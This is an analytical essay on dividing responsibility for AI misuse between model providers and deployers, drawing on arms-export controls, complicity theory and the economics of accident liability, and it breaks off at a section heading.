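# Dividing Responsibility Between AI Model Providers and the Deployers Who Direct Them

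## What providers and deployers do, and why arms transfers are a useful comparison

Usually, one company trains an AI model and supplies access to it, and another organisation uses it for purposes and on targets that it chooses. Someone who deliberately uses a model to do harm is plainly to blame. It is harder to decide how much responsibility the company that built the model shares, and whether it should have turned the customer away or noticed what the customer was doing. Governments that export weapons have faced a similar question for decades, and their long record can be compared with the much shorter one of AI companies.

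US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people living in the country without permission, uses a tool from the software firm Palantir named ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). The tool helps officers pull information out of records such as rap sheets and warrants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, a January 2026 report on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) list of its AI uses. According to the DHS list entry, the tool runs on commercially available large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to read and write it), and officers check the results before they act. So one company trained the language model, Palantir built a tool on it, and ICE decides whom to look for. FedScoop names Palantir and ICE but not the company that trained the model.

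### Who knows what, and who can change it

In that chain, the company that trained the model is the provider. Palantir is an intermediary, a firm between the provider and the organisation that wants the work done. Cloud platforms and resellers often play the same role. ICE is the deployer because it uses the model and decides the purposes and targets. The officer who operates the system is the end user. The arms trade uses "end user" slightly differently, to mean the body that finally holds the weapon, and EU law extends "provider" to firms that build systems on another company's model.

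None of these parties sees the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Queen Mary University of London paper partly funded by Microsoft, describes how knowledge is divided among them. The company that trains a model knows the model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not what people will do with it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular job are often smaller and less expert, although any harm will happen in the setting they adapted it for. The organisation that uses the model understands its own plans best, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. The person the system acts on had no say at any of these stages.

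The power to change things is divided along similar lines. A provider can retrain the model, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can also filter requests or close an account. An intermediary decides which databases the tool connects to and which searches appear on the screen. A deployer can make rules for its staff and review their search logs, while an officer can do little more than decline to run a search. These powers are often more limited than they appear. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Brown (2023) warned that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A firm that uses a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, can restrict its own product but cannot fix the underlying model.

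Reed and colleagues conclude from this division that placing every duty on one party makes that party liable for things it could neither know nor control. They were writing about autonomous systems that do something nobody wanted. Misuse is different because whoever chose the harmful purpose knows what is going on. Ignorance can excuse only the other parties, and how far it excuses them depends on what they could have found out. A provider that never asked what a customer wanted the model for has a weaker excuse than one that asked and was lied to.

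The labels also blur when a firm sells a tool with some of its purposes already chosen. Flock Safety, a US company whose cameras record passing vehicles for the police, has built a tool called OS Investigate. Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. Fourteen of its ready-made prompts need no number plate, name or physical description. One is written to find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and compile a detailed file on three of them. Flock says it is still testing the tool, and the files did not show what checks run on its servers. A police force would choose whether to run that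 prompt, but Flock wrote the search it carries out. Flock is then more than a conduit, and it seems fair to treat it as a deployer for the part of the purpose it decided.

### Three kinds of misuse

Sometimes the deployer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The account holders used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug its code. By their own description, the tool looked for online calls to join protests about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI closed the accounts, which reached the right people because the account holders themselves had the objectionable purpose.

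In other cases an honest deployer has a dishonest customer. Suppose a firm builds a background-checking service on a hosted language model and sells it to landlords, and a man signs up as a landlord to trace a former partner who has moved away from him. The provider has a contract with the firm and has probably never heard of the man. Only the firm is in a position to notice that his searches do not look like a landlord's.

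The remaining kind involves strangers who steal a password or an access key, or buy access from a person who had no right to sell it, and use the model under another customer's name. Here the deployer may be a victim too, though perhaps a careless one. If a police officer looks up a neighbour out of spite, that is misuse by the deployer, because the police force gave the officer access and is the body that can read the logs and impose discipline.

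The distinction matters because a safeguard against one kind can be useless against another. A provider that investigates its customers before it supplies them may catch a dishonest deployer. But it would rightly approve the background-checking firm, and its investigation would not stop the false landlord or the use of a stolen key.

### Hosted and open-weight models

What a provider can do after release depends mainly on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. If the model is hosted, the file stays on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls, and every request passes through them. The provider can then record requests, block some of them, cut off a customer or replace the model with a corrected version. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it privately, alter it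 with further training and share copies. The provider can take down its download page, but copies already downloaded keep working. Its effective decisions therefore come before publication: whether to release the weights at all, what to leave out of the training, and which licence to attach.

Both forms of supply appear in the Peer Review case. The operators used ChatGPT, a hosted service, to help with their code. That code most often specified a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to power the monitoring tool through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own machines. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but it could not see whether, how or where the tool was used, or confirm the claims in the sales pitches. Meta would have known no more if the operators ran their own copy, because no requests would have reached it. OpenAI is the only source for this account,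 which calls for some care because it attributes the surveillance itself to a competitor's model. The point about control does not depend on that account, because it follows from how open weights work.

A provider that hosts its model still can't always tell whether a use is abusive. A request to translate a text, modify some code or build a website can serve an honest project or an abusive one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in this grey zone, where only context would distinguish the two. The provider may not have that context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of an operation. One provider might therefore see only a batch of harmless-looking translations.

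Many arrangements fall between the two forms. A cloud company can host an open-weight model for its own customers. The cloud company can then monitor those customers and cut off their access, but the model's maker cannot. A provider can also agree not to store what a customer sends, which gives up much of its ability to review later how the customer used a model it still hosts.

### How an arms transfer works

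People who argue about responsibility for AI often use analogies, and the analogy they choose tends to determine their answer. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim recorded several from a discussion that AI Singapore, a research programme, held with people from industry, government and universities. If a model is like a raw material, its maker is responsible for its general soundness but not for particular uses. If it is like a component with a good deal of design in it, a customer might trace a fault back to the maker. A third analogy compared the maker to a school, which nobody holds responsible for what its graduates do. The first two analogies also draw attention to products that fail, whereas a misused model typically works properly.

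Arms exports are a closer comparison on that point. A weapon that kills the wrong people has often functioned as designed, and the supplier knew from the outset that the recipient would decide where to aim it. The United States is the largest supplier. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states that the country has supplied more than 100 foreign partners and that transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024.

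A transfer between governments begins when a foreign government asks for particular equipment or training. The supplying state then assesses the risk of agreeing, partly by looking at how the recipient has behaved before. US law forbids sales and deliveries to a partner that has used American arms in substantial violation of the agreed terms, and it requires the government to notify Congress of certain transfers.

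If the answer is still yes, the two sides sign an end-use agreement, in which the recipient accepts terms for using the arms, keeping them safe and transferring them to others. For a specific purchase, GAO explains, these terms are part of a letter of offer and acceptance. A Section 505 agreement, which is a broader, treaty-like bilateral document, covers items that the United States provides under various other programmes. Where no agreement specifies the permitted purposes, the Arms Export Control Act provides a default list, which includes internal security and legitimate self-defence.

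Next, the recipient takes physical control of the equipment on delivery, and the supplier begins monitoring it. US officials posted abroad must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while on other business. For some equipment, such as night-vision devices, they also inspect storage sites every year and count the items by serial number. However, GAO found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for a wrong purpose.

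US law distinguishes three ways in which a recipient can break its promises:

- A purpose violation is use for something the United States did not authorise, for example an attack with weapons that it supplied only for self-defence.
- A transfer violation means passing the arms to a party that lacks US approval. One American official suspected this after noticing markings on supplied vehicles that pointed to a different military unit.
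- A security violation is a failure to keep the arms safe. Another inspection turned up missing night-vision devices.

A violation is substantial if it involves a large quantity of arms or has grave consequences. If the President or Congress determines that a substantial violation has occurred, the partner becomes ineligible for further transfers until the President finds that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not happen again. This penalty does not recover weapons already delivered.

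Most of these categories carry over to AI fairly well. A deployer that uses a model against peaceful dissidents, in breach of the provider's terms, has committed something like a purpose violation, and one that leaves its access key on a public website has committed something like a security violation. Transfer is the exception. An army that passes on its missiles without permission has broken its agreement, but a software company may have bought access to a model specifically to resell it as part of a product. A ban on onward supply would end much of the trade, so a provider has to say which kinds it accepts.

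### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Arms | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier withdraw supply? | It can stop future deliveries, but the recipient keeps what it has | Yes, often within minutes | No, existing copies keep working |
| Can the supplier see the use? | Partly, through inspections, news reports and intelligence | Requests and outputs, unless it has agreed not to store them; seldom the purpose behind them | No, when others run the model |
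| How many customers? | For the United States, more than 100 foreign partners | From a few large contracts to millions of accounts | Unknown, because anyone may download |
| How easy is copying? | Hard; it takes a factory and expertise | Hard while the weights stay secret, though people can share or steal access | Very easy |
| Who is the supplier? | A state sells the arms or licenses their export | A company, which sets most of the terms | A company or research group, which sets a licence and can rarely check on it |

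Arms exporters have had to ask whether they knew their customer, what promise they obtained and whether they checked again after delivery. It is reasonable to ask the same questions of an AI provider, but the comparison does not settle the answers. How much to expect of a provider depends on how it releases the model. The provider of a hosted model never hands it over, so it keeps a control that no rifle exporter has, and it has a weaker case for claiming that customers are beyond its reach. The publisher of an open-weight model has less control than the exporter, because model weights, unlike rifles, can be copied.

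Having far more customers, however, makes monitoring harder for AI providers than for arms exporters. A government with a hundred or so recipients can post staff in their capitals, while a company with millions of accounts has to rely mostly on software to flag the ones a person should review. Monitoring accounts also intrudes on privacy in a way that counting missiles in a depot does not, because it involves examining what large numbers of innocent people have typed. Most of them are writing letters or fixing code, and it would be absurd to treat them with the level of suspicion appropriate to the sale of explosives.

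The supplier's standing differs too. When the US government refuses arms to another government, it is judging another state under laws that Congress passed and can amend. A company that refuses a model to a police force or an army may have good reasons, and it can certainly cut off access, but it is an unelected private business judging a public authority, perhaps one in its own country.

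## Tests for deciding who should answer

People who argue about a misused AI model often apply different tests of responsibility without noticing. Four are common: who knew or should have known about the misuse, who could have prevented it, who chose the harmful purpose, and who profited. These tests can identify different parties in a single case. In the earlier example of the background-checking firm, the man who posed as a landlord to trace a former partner chose the purpose. The firm, as the deployer, had the best chance of noticing him. The provider could have shut down the whole service, and both companies earned money from his searches.

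### Knowledge, prevention, purpose and profit

A company that supplies a customer it knows to be planning a crime deserves far more blame than one that had no idea. Holding companies responsible for what they should have known stops them from protecting themselves by not looking. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) grades everyone who shaped an AI system's output on a scale from American criminal law, in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its maker shaped the odds without picking the side that came up, so it is responsible for what it knew or should have known about the bad outcomes.

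A provider with a million accounts knows that some customers will abuse its model, but not which ones. This general knowledge supports a duty to take general precautions and little more. That changes when the provider receives a specific warning. If a women's refuge writes that somebody is using a background-checking service to find the refuge's residents, the provider can no longer plead ignorance about that service. The deployer will usually find out sooner, because it can see in its own records that an account searches for the same woman every week and never for a tenant.

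The prevention test has a long history in the law on defective products. *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* quotes the American judge Roger Traynor, who argued in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that the law should place responsibility "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards". Traynor had faulty goods in mind, but his reasoning also applies to a product that works as designed. A provider can train its model to refuse some requests and can close accounts. A deployer can check that its landlords own property. The test's weakness is that too many people pass it. An electricity company could stop every misuse in a data centre by cutting the power, but nobody thinks it should. The test must also take into account how burdensome prevention would be and how much harm it would avoid.

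Who chose the harmful purpose matters, but it should not be the only test. Most people's first instinct is to blame whoever made that choice, such as a deployer that uses a general tool to hunt down dissidents. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) recalls how the French sociologist Bruno Latour treated the same instinct in the American debate over guns. Latour rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people, because a person holding a gun can do things that neither the person nor the gun could do alone. Singhal adds that only people and institutions can be called to account, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In the landlord case, neither company chose the purpose. If purpose were the only test, the woman could seek redress only from a man who may have used a false name.

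The case for looking at profit comes from enterprise liability. Pushaw recounts how the legal scholars Fleming James, Friedrich Kessler and William Prosser developed this theory over three decades. They wanted businesses to pay for injuries their products caused to consumers, so that accidents would become a cost of doing business. A victim of AI misuse is often not a customer, which if anything strengthens the argument, since she got no benefit from the product and agreed to none of its risks. But profit is poor evidence of fault. The provider may have earned a few cents from the false landlord, and the publisher of a free open-weight model may have earned nothing. Profit is better evidence of motive, because a provider that charges by use has a financial reason not to look too hard at a large customer.

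Knowledge and purpose mainly help decide who is to blame, while prevention and profit mainly help decide who should pay. It helps to treat blame and payment separately because a company can owe compensation without having done anything shameful.

### Complicity in someone else's wrong

Philosophers discuss a supplier's share of the blame as complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. One of the fullest accounts, Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), began with humanitarian work, where doctors sometimes have to deal with warlords to reach the sick. The book argues that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make a person complicit, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aims or join in any common action.

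Lepora and Goodin distinguish contributors from co-principals, who commit the wrong together. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they hold that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies this distinction to technology. In its examples, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses of it, perhaps blamelessly, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that sells general access is at most a contributor, but one whose engineers tailor the system to an abusive use is a co-principal.

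For contributors, blame depends on four things, which the essay sets out as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the main act was. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew both that it was contributing and that the act was wrong. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm, whether the helper could undo it and whether the helper took part in the planning. Responsibility multiplies both terms, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame. Because the two terms are added, a supplier with no interest in the crime can still be to blame through the first term.

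A hosted provider's responsibility can therefore increase even if its product stays the same. Its responsibility is low before it has any warning about a customer. After a credible report, it knows what it is contributing to and can still withdraw, so continuing to serve the customer is a new choice. The publisher of an open-weight model makes one irreversible decision, with only general knowledge of what people may do. Any blame must rest on what it should have foreseen at release.

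Suppliers often reply that refusing a sale would be pointless because a competitor would make it. Under Lepora and Goodin's scheme, a contribution is essential only if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, as when someone smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin who has no other way of getting one. If three other companies would have sold the same model on the same day, the supplier's help was less than essential, which reduces its blame but does not remove it.

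The threshold for complicity in this account is deliberately low. Hugo Slim, reviewing the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, explains that the aim is to make people recognise early that they have "a case to answer". Someone with a case to answer may still have acted well. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving Jews from the Holocaust. Slim admires the book but finds the final framework a bit clunky and expects some readers to think it too permissive. The formula also has no units, so two people can enter different values and reach opposite verdicts, which makes it better for identifying which facts matter than for measuring guilt.

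Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues that people become accountable for what a group does by intending to do their part in it, whether or not their part affected the result. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes these as individual intentions with a collective content. On this view, the competitor argument fails, because a provider that intends to take part in a customer's project cannot excuse itself by saying that the project would have gone ahead anyway.

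The theory's implications for a careless supplier are less clear. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) describes two partners who plan a bank robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows that he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the customer's police record and did not. A guard is killed. Unlike the driver, the dealer did not intend to take part in a robbery, so participation seems the wrong charge against him. His fault is that he skipped a check. Kutz's theory leaves room for that kind of fault because, as *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out, he treats complicity as an addition to the responsibility people have for harm they cause directly. Most AI providers whose customers turn out to be criminals are in the dealer's position, and the complaint against them is carelessness.

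### Whether a later free choice clears the supplier

A supplier can argue that an adult freely chose to do wrong between its sale and the harm, which is a stronger defense than ignorance. On this view, tracing the harm back past that choice treats the wrongdoer as if they couldn't have chosen otherwise. The argument protects ordinary commerce, since few people could sell knives or ladders if they had to answer for what every buyer did with them.

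But it fails in the dealer's case. The reason to check a gun buyer's record is that some buyers will choose to commit crimes. If that choice cleared the dealer, the duty to check would not apply in the very cases it exists for. The same is true of any precaution against misuse, including an AI provider's. Blaming a careless supplier also does not make the wrongdoer any less guilty, because blame is not a fixed amount that people have to divide among themselves.

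A user's free choice limits how much a supplier has to foresee. Hilbert would examine whether the user's instructions mainly determined the harmful result and whether the user bypassed reasonable safeguards. If so, responsibility moves towards the user, although the company keeps some if its safeguards were inadequate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer who argues that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The developer would have to prove the user's identity and the jailbreak, and possibly that its safeguards were adequate. On this view, a user's free choice is a defence for suppliers that took proper care. How courts treat the point, and when a supplier counts as aiding a crime, are separate legal questions.

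### The economics of accidents

Economists have a fairly exact definition of "proper care." They set blame aside and look for the rule that minimizes total social costs, which Shavell (2002) defines in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* as everyone's spending on care plus the expected loss (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). His two parties are an injurer and a victim, but the reasoning also works for two companies that could each prevent harm to a stranger.

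Suppose that one serious misuse of the background-checking service would do $1,000,000 of harm. The provider can spend $8,000 a year to look for patterns of use that suggest stalking, and the deployer can spend $5,000 to verify its landlords. The figures are invented.

| Who takes care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
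| Provider only | 2.5% | $25,000 | $8,000 | $33,000 |
| Deployer only | 2% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $13,000 | $23,000 |

Both companies should take care. The provider's precaution costs more than the deployer's and is less effective, but even when the deployer is careful, the provider can reduce expected harm by another $10,000 by spending $8,000.

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, proposed in 1970 that the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at least cost. Here that is the deployer. Suppose the deployer alone is strictly liable, so it pays for the harm however careful it was. It expects to pay $40,000 if it takes no care. Spending $5,000 on care reduces that to $20,000, so it takes care. The provider takes no care because it pays nothing for the harm. The total expected cost falls to $25,000,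 most of the possible reduction.

An equal split of strict liability gives the same result, though it looks fairer. Once the deployer is careful, the provider's care would reduce the expected harm by $10,000, but the provider pays for only half the harm, so it saves $5,000 and will not spend $8,000 on care. No other split solves the problem, because the provider needs at least an 80 per cent share before its care pays for itself, and the deployer needs at least a third when the provider is careful. Those shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

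Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a party pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires care of both companies. If only the deployer is careful, the provider is liable for the full $20,000 of expected harm, which it can avoid by spending $8,000 on care. If only the provider is careful, the deployer is liable for $25,000, which it can avoid by spending $5,000. Both therefore take care, and the total cost falls to $23,000. The incentive is stronger because taking care removes a company's entire liability instead of only part of it.

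The negligence rule has drawbacks that the total doesn't show. When both companies are careful, the remaining $10,000 of expected harm falls on the victims, who can recover only from the man himself. Prices then don't reflect that harm, so companies may run more of these services than they would if they had to pay for it. The court also needs to know nearly everything in the table. If the provider's precaution cost $11,000 instead of $8,000, requiring it would waste $1,000. Shavell also points out that a court can require only the kinds of care it can observe. It can check a driver's speed but not how often he looks in the mirror. Similarly, it could establish that a provider had a team reviewing suspicious accounts, but would find it much harder to judge how carefully the team worked.

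Sole deployer liability can also reach $23,000, because a deployer that bears the full loss would pay the provider $8,000 to save itself $10,000. Hay and Spier (2005) prove a general version of this in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. If customers can pay for all the harm they do, and can see how safe a product is before they buy it, liability on customers alone produces the right level of safety throughout. The case for making providers liable therefore depends partly on whether deployers can judge a model's safeguards and bargain over them. A large bank may be able to, but a start-up that accepts standard terms online probably can't.

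### When the deployer cannot pay

Now suppose the deployer owns only $100,000, so it cannot lose more than that, however large the damages. If it takes no care, it has a 4 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $4,000. Taking care costs $5,000 and still leaves a 2 per cent chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $7,000. The deployer therefore stops taking care. If only the deployer is liable, nobody is then careful, and the total cost goes back up to $40,000.

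Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer treats liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets, and that the effect is weaker under negligence. In the example, the deployer needs $250,000 in assets before care is worthwhile under sole strict liability, and $200,000 under negligence with a careful provider. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), early-stage companies with limited funds often provide AI legal services, and their potential liability can far exceed their assets. Many also limit their liability by contract.

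Hay and Spier's answer is to make the customer pay first and the manufacturer cover whatever the customer cannot. In the example the provider would owe the remaining $900,000. Without care it would expect to pay $36,000. With care its own costs fall to $30,500, so it takes care even though the deployer does not. The totals under each rule, assuming that neither company can pay or compel the other to be careful, are:

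| Rule | Deployer can pay in full | Deployer owns $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Provider alone, strict | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Deployer alone, strict | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Equal split, strict | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, care required of both | $23,000 | $33,000 |
| Deployer first, provider covers the shortfall | $25,000 | $33,000 |

When the deployer is poor, negligence and the shortfall rule reach the same total, but the victim recovers at most $100,000 under negligence, because the careful provider owes nothing, and everything under the shortfall rule. Dividing liability by relative fault can also leave the victim undercompensated when one party has no money, unless the law makes the others pay its share. Colorado adopted this kind of division in 2026 for certain discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

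Hay and Spier assumed that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it, but a provider that hosts its model keeps that control. If the provider owed the shortfall and was already careful itself, the deployer's care would reduce the provider's expected bill from $22,500 to $9,000. The provider would then have good reason to insist that the deployer verify its landlords, or even to pay the $5,000 itself, and the total would return to $23,000. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot control the people who run it in this way, so making the publisher liable for the shortfall would do less good.

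Making suppliers pay for harm can also backfire. In another of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one per cent do $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, it must charge at least $13. The harmless buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful ones still buy. The example depends on the seller being unable to tell its customers apart. A provider can avoid much of this problem if it can identify risky customers and charge them more or refuse them, but not if it sells anonymously to millions of people at a single price.

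Another remedy is insurance, which has to be compulsory because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, a company has no reason to insure against losses it will never have to pay. The paper cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental cases, and findings that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes. But in Shavell's model, the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see if the deployer verifies its landlords. If so, the insurer can charge a careless firm more, and the firm will take care. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has even less reason to be careful than one that might lose its own $100,000.

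### Division by role, control and exposure

The software industry prefers to divide duties by each company's role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the trade association BSA (also known as the Business Software Alliance), argues that developers "generally lack information" about how other companies deploy their tools. Deployers are usually best placed to see how a system is used and to hear complaints. BSA compares this division to privacy law, which distinguishes the company that decides why to process personal data from the one that processes it on the first company's instructions.

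BSA accepts that developers and deployers should both owe a duty of care, but it opposes strict liability. In BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, its lobbyist Craig Albright argues that a bakery's egg supplier should not be liable when the bakery undercooks its pies. The accident example gives him some support, since a negligence rule produced the lowest total when both companies could pay.

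The best objection is to the claim about information. Unlike an egg supplier, a hosted provider stays connected to its product, so some of what it does not know about its customers results from how it set up its business. Providers and deployers can also share what they know. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, recommended that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report actual effects back. BSA could fairly answer that requests seldom reveal a purpose and that business customers do not want their supplier reading them. Those are good reasons to limit what providers must look for, but they do not excuse a provider that ignored a specific complaint.

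In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing project Drupal, assigns responsibility according to what each party controls. Model developers answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Several parties may be responsible for one incident, because each had a different chance to prevent it. He points to American bars, which in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then drives and hurts someone. The example also shows that control needs to be combined with knowledge, since the bar is at fault for serving someone it could see was drunk.

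Tying responsibility to control is difficult because a company can give control away. A provider has less control once it agrees not to store its customers' requests or publishes its model's weights, but it would be odd if that automatically reduced what it had to answer for. Buytaert partly addresses this by holding the developer responsible for the decision to release. The principle works better if it covers the control a company could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it has at the time of the harm. A company may still have good reasons to give up control, such as privacy or competition, but it should have to state them.

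A third view starts from incentives. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw on Shavell to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce harm at the lowest cost, and that where several parties can help, leaving any of them without exposure "invites under-investment by that party". The provider underinvests in this way when only the deployer is liable. But exposure alone is not enough. Under the equal split, the provider owes half a million dollars if things go wrong and still spends nothing on care, because care would cost more than the provider's share of the benefit.

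The argument from exposure also has no obvious stopping point. Hay and Spier recall the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck, and ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the rental firm should all have been liable. The same question applies to the chip maker and the electricity supplier behind an AI model. The accident model suggests a limit, which is that a party should have to take care only where the harm prevented would outweigh the burden of taking care. The electricity supplier plainly falls outside that limit, because it could stop a misuse only by cutting off everyone else as well. A hosted provider that has received a credible warning about one customer falls within it, since checking takes little effort and could prevent a great deal of harm.

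## Vetting the customer before supply

Before a sale, a supplier has no misuse to investigate, so it must rely on what the customer says about itself, what others know about the customer, and a forecast of what the customer will do. Governments that export arms therefore ask the buyer for a signed statement and sometimes send an official to verify it. They may also check the record of the unit that will receive the weapons and assess the risk that the recipient will use them to commit atrocities. AI providers ask ordinary customers for much less, though they have begun to question the few who want help with hacking or virology.

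### The buyer's word

Exporting governments commonly ask for an end-user certificate before they license a sale. In it, the buyer or the buyer's government names the final recipient of the goods, states their intended use and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. The certificate creates a record and makes lying easier to punish, but it relies on information from the party with the most reason to lie.

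Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes an example of such a lie. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They included German-made magnetometers, which the manager wanted to buy through a distributor in China, supposedly for a customer doing civilian biomedical work. The emails that Claude helped draft presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation and would have looked to a supplier like routine requests for a quote. The manager's briefings to the bureau's director, also written with Claude, described the plan as a way to get around European trade controls.

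GAO once tested how American sellers handle claims of this kind. Gregory Kutz, then a GAO director (not the philosopher Christopher Kutz), described the test to Congress in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009). Between May 2008 and June 2009, his investigators invented several people and a front company, set up a website for the company, and rented mailboxes in the United States as its address. They then approached manufacturers and distributors about twelve kinds of sensitive item.

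The investigators bought ten of the items for a little over $14,000. One was a $735 triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch that has medical uses and can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Others were a night-vision scope of a type American troops were using in the field and an engine-monitoring computer for the F-16 fighter. A distributor lent them an eleventh item, a pair of encrypted military radios, after seeing only a driving licence. It also offered one investigator a job selling more. They did not buy the twelfth item, an oscilloscope, because it cost over $7,500, but its distributor confirmed that it would have sold them one without any verification.

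The sellers who did check their customers are more instructive, because their checks failed to expose the deception. Four accepted end-user statements full of false details. A body armour dealer asked for military identification and accepted a fake. The same dealer noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed, rang the credit card company, heard that the card was valid and took this as proof that the customer was real. The seller of the F-16 computer searched public records for a fictitious person and found nothing suspicious. The night-vision distributor normally sold only to soldiers and police, but it bypassed this restriction by signing up the front company as a reseller, which would have let the investigators buy in bulk.

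These were sales inside the United States, where the law did not require sellers to vet buyers, although a seller could be liable if it had reason to know that the buyer meant to export the goods. The test therefore did not measure how well export licensing works. The investigators also picked items that foreign governments and terrorist groups were known to want, so ten out of twelve is not a failure rate for the trade. But they then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a staging point for smuggling, and the boxes passed through US customs unopened, which showed that a buyer willing to lie to an American seller could avoid the licensing system altogether.

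### Going to look

American officials check buyers' claims for some exports. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which began in 1990 according to the Federation of American Scientists, covers arms that private companies export under government licence. Before granting a licence, the department may check that the foreign buyer exists and that the proposed deal is genuine. It can check again before shipment or after delivery.

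The latest annual figures, which the trade law firm behind Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* summarised, cover fiscal year 2025. Officials began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable. The main causes were:

| Cause of an unfavourable finding | 2024 | 2025 |
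|---|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information, or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of goods | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 counts add up to more than the roughly 95 unfavourable cases, so some cases must have had several causes. Few of these findings require proof of a lie. The most common is that somebody would not answer questions, which is often sufficient reason for a supplier not to go ahead.

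The 27 per cent is not the share of all arms buyers who are dishonest, because the department uses matches against a watch list to pick out applications for possible checks. The list has about 295,000 names, and the department reviewed 173,514 matches against it in 2025. The figure also combines checks before a licence with checks after delivery. The share was more than 40 per cent in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, and more than a third in 2024, according to the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The fall may mean that applicants have become more honest, but it could equally mean that officials checked a wider range of companies in 2025, including more innocent ones.

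### The recipient's record

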